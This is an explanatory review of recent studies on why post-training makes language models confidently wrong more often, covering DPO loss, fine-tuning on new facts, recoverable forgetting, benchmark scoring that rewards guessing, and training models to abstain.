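Huang and colleagues compared five open base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They called an error confident if the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities was at least 0.95. Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, give the percentage of confident answers that were wrong.

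| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7 | 23.5 |

Confident right answers also became more common, rising from 1,406 to 4,996 in Llama. But confident errors rose faster, so a high probability became a much weaker sign that an answer was right.

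Some of the increase came from the chat format. In a separate comparison, Mistral's confident errors rose from 63 to 1,630 with its usual chat template, but only to 864 with a plain question-and-answer prompt. Removing the chat format thus eliminated about half of Mistral's increase, and it eliminated two thirds of the increase in Qwen3 8B and 85 percent in Llama 3 8B. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the increase, but their counts don't support this for every model.

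The study's results conflict on whether post-training made the models less accurate overall. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in the main comparison but rose by 9 to 15 points in a breakdown by dataset. The counts in the breakdown match those from the experiment on chat formats, so the choice of prompt may explain the reversal.

When the post-trained models were confidently wrong, the right answer's first token often ranked far from first. Its median rank on PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, was 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen, compared with 6 and 5 on TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues describe the right token as suppressed. However, it ranked first in almost the same share of confident errors before post-training (4.1 percent) as after (3.8 percent), and these figures come from different sets of questions. Showing that post-training pushed right answers down would require following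 the same questions from the base model to the post-trained one.

### Sharper probabilities

Post-training may act partly like a lower temperature, which raises confidence without changing the ranking of answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar effect in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (average confidence minus accuracy) was 9.3 points higher after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning, while accuracy changed by only half a point. Dividing the logits by a suitable temperature removed almost all of the added overconfidence.

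Such sharpening doesn't affect greedy answers, but it makes other answers rarer in samples. Huang and colleagues took questions that Mistral had confidently answered wrong and sampled new answers at a temperature of 0.7. Mistral repeated the same wrong answer in 68 percent of cases and gave the right one in about 7 percent.

They also followed Tülu 3, an open project that publishes a version of Llama 3.1 8B after every stage of post-training. For these models, the margin is the average gap between the two highest logits at the first token, whether or not either token is correct.

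| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers wrong (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4.1 | 1.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8.0 | 1.47 |
| Preference training | 621 | 11.6 | 1.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13.5 | 2.02 |

Huang and colleagues mainly blame the loss function used in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Let $\Delta$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. With σ as the logistic function and β as a constant, the loss and its derivative are

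$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The derivative is never zero, so training always pushes the gap wider. If the model has no information about which response is true, this makes it more confident in a guess.

But the pressure fades quickly, falling to little more than 1 percent of its initial strength when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 5. In Tülu 3, confident errors had already quadrupled before preference training. Huang and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that caps the gap, starting from a post-trained Mistral model with 1,615 confident errors. After one pass through the data, the model had 1,630 with ordinary DPO and 1,591 with the capped version. After eight passes, it had 2,409 with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the capped version. So the lack of a cap explains the harm from prolonged preference training better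 than it explains the jump from base to post-trained models.

### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

Post-training can also teach a model facts it didn't have. In 2024, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on such facts gave wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later studies with similar results for long answers and for individual claims in instruction data.

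Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They asked the model each question with 20 different sets of worked examples, and counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and unknown if it never was. They trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on known facts left out of the training data. Accuracy on these peaked at 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78 percent as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

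Learning new facts might make a model less accurate on old ones because it gets into the habit of answering whether or not it knows, runs out of storage space, or confuses the new facts with similar old ones. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million new facts with realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while codes never reduced it by more than 4. Names that mixed the two styles fell in between. The model learned the same number of facts with each kind of name and always had to answer, so neither habit nor a general lack of space explains the difference well.

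Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simplified model of memory. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the logit of a country $y$ for Milan by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, $u$ is a country's unembedding vector, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of these vectors weighted by the model's current prediction. The unit vectors $k$ are the network's internal representations of Bergadena and Milan. If their dot product is 0.7, a step that raises Greece's logit by 1 for Bergadena also raises it by 0.7 for Milan. After enough such steps, Greece's logit for Milan can exceed Italy's even if Italy's hasn't fallen, so the model can give a wrong answer while still associating Milan with Italy.

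### Whether the old facts are erased

Kaplan and colleagues leave open whether the old facts are gone or only harder to recall. Palit, Draye and colleagues tested this in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). They selected facts the model recalled correctly, then trained it only on new ones. The new facts in one run were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, and those in the other were about real products and their manufacturers.

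Recall of the old facts dropped sharply in both runs. With the invented people, it then recovered as training continued, although the training text contained none of the old facts. The model must still have stored the facts that came back. With the real products, recall never recovered by itself.

Palit and colleagues then subtracted the largest rank-one component from the total change to each weight matrix. This component is the single pattern that accounts for the most change. Subtracting it restored most of the lost facts in both runs, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size did nothing. Their explanation is that training on new facts shifts all the hidden states in a common direction, toward the new answers. For example, if Olympia has a logit of 5 and the new answers have logits of about 3, a shift that adds 3 to all the new answers raises them to about 6, above Olympia,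 and removing the shift makes Olympia the top answer again.

The slower decline that remained after the subtraction came from changes specific to each fact, which no single correction can undo. The proportions of recoverable and lasting loss may also differ in other experiments. Palit and colleagues chose new answers that didn't overlap with the old ones, but in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments the new and old facts had the same kinds of answers, such as countries. In Palit and colleagues' simplified network, removing the common shift barely helped old facts whose answers overlapped with the new ones. More of the 15-point loss in Qwen could therefore be lasting damage. Applying the same subtraction to Qwen, and testing the lost facts in their original passages, would show how many it still encodes.

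### When fine-tuning helps recall

In Palit and colleagues' experiment, recall of the old facts rose slightly before it collapsed. Training on documents that state facts made the model more likely to continue with an answer than with other text. This corrected some cases where the model already gave the right answer a higher probability than the other possible answers.

Kaplan and colleagues found a larger gain when they fine-tuned Qwen on 15,000 ordinary instructions. Accuracy on a separate set of facts fell from 82.0 to 79.5 percent with standard fine-tuning, but rose to 86.0 percent when they updated only the attention parts of the network and to 85.2 percent when they penalised the model for departing from its earlier output distribution. In the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, attention-only training had taught the model almost none of them, so its 4-point gain here probably came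 from facts already stored. Some of the gain may only reflect familiarity with the question format.

Fine-tuning a model on well-known facts can preserve its recall of familiar facts but may make barely accessible ones harder to recall. Kaplan and colleagues tested Qwen on facts that it showed some sign of encoding but had never given as its top answer with any of the 20 sets of examples. Its accuracy on these facts was about 15 to 17 percent before fine-tuning and 4 to 5 percent after fine-tuning on well-known facts alone.

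### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because most benchmarks reward it. They compare models to students, who gain nothing by leaving an exam question blank. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

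A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs $c$ points, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only if $p > c/(1+c)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty must be

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. A model that answers all 100 questions on a test, with a 60 percent chance of being right on each, would average 60 points under ordinary grading. With a 3-point penalty, it would average 60 − 3 × 40 = −60, so it would score higher by saying "I don't know" every time.

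Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers more than abstentions, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. The scoring arithmetic shows which behavior scores best, but not how strongly benchmark scores shape post-training. It also concerns only whether a model should answer. A model that ranks Seattle above Olympia as the capital of Washington may decline to answer when wrong answers are penalized, but no penalty will change its ranking.

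### Tests of penalty scoring

An evaluator can apply the penalty without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for products that answer questions from retrieved documents. It deducts 4 points per error, which sets the threshold at 80 percent.

Moon instead tested whether models follow a rule stated in the prompt. The rule comes from the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining, which leads to the same threshold. Moon reports that four frontier models in that paper abstained more as $t$ rose, but still scored worse at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent than they would have by always abstaining.

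Moon's own tests covered 12 versions of four open models, taken from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 75 percent, the versions abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the abstention rate by less than a percentage point. The rate was already too high to rise much, but four other models that abstained on only 38 to 66 percent of questions also barely responded to the threshold.

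Frequent abstention can also hide facts that a model recalls. With the extra line and a threshold of 50 percent, the final version of OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those questions, it got about 155 (32 percent) right. Huang and colleagues told Qwen3 8B to say "I do not know" if it was unsure, which eliminated 75 percent of its confident errors but also 35 percent of its confident right answers.

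The models had more information about their own accuracy than their decisions reflected. Moon converted each model's P(True) for its own answer into a calibrated probability and applied the threshold outside the model. At a threshold of 50 percent, this policy answered an average of 46 percent of questions, and 71 percent of those answers were right. At 75 percent, it answered 17 percent of questions, and 82 percent of those answers were right. But the policy depends on suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at the 75 percent threshold, it scored worse than always abstaining.

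### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that do this. TruthRL deducts 1 point for each error, which fixes the threshold at 50 percent. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's method uses an adjustable confidence target and largely preserves the model's other abilities.

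Moon used supervised fine-tuning on examples with thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. At a threshold of 75 percent, which was not in the training examples, Qwen 2.5 7B scored worse than always abstaining before the training and better afterward. The training worked less well for OLMo 3 7B, which answered 31 percent of questions at a threshold of 50 percent but only 17 percent at the more lenient threshold of 30 percent. How often it abstained also depended on the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 75 percent, it answered 1 percent of questions, but more than 90 percent when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words".
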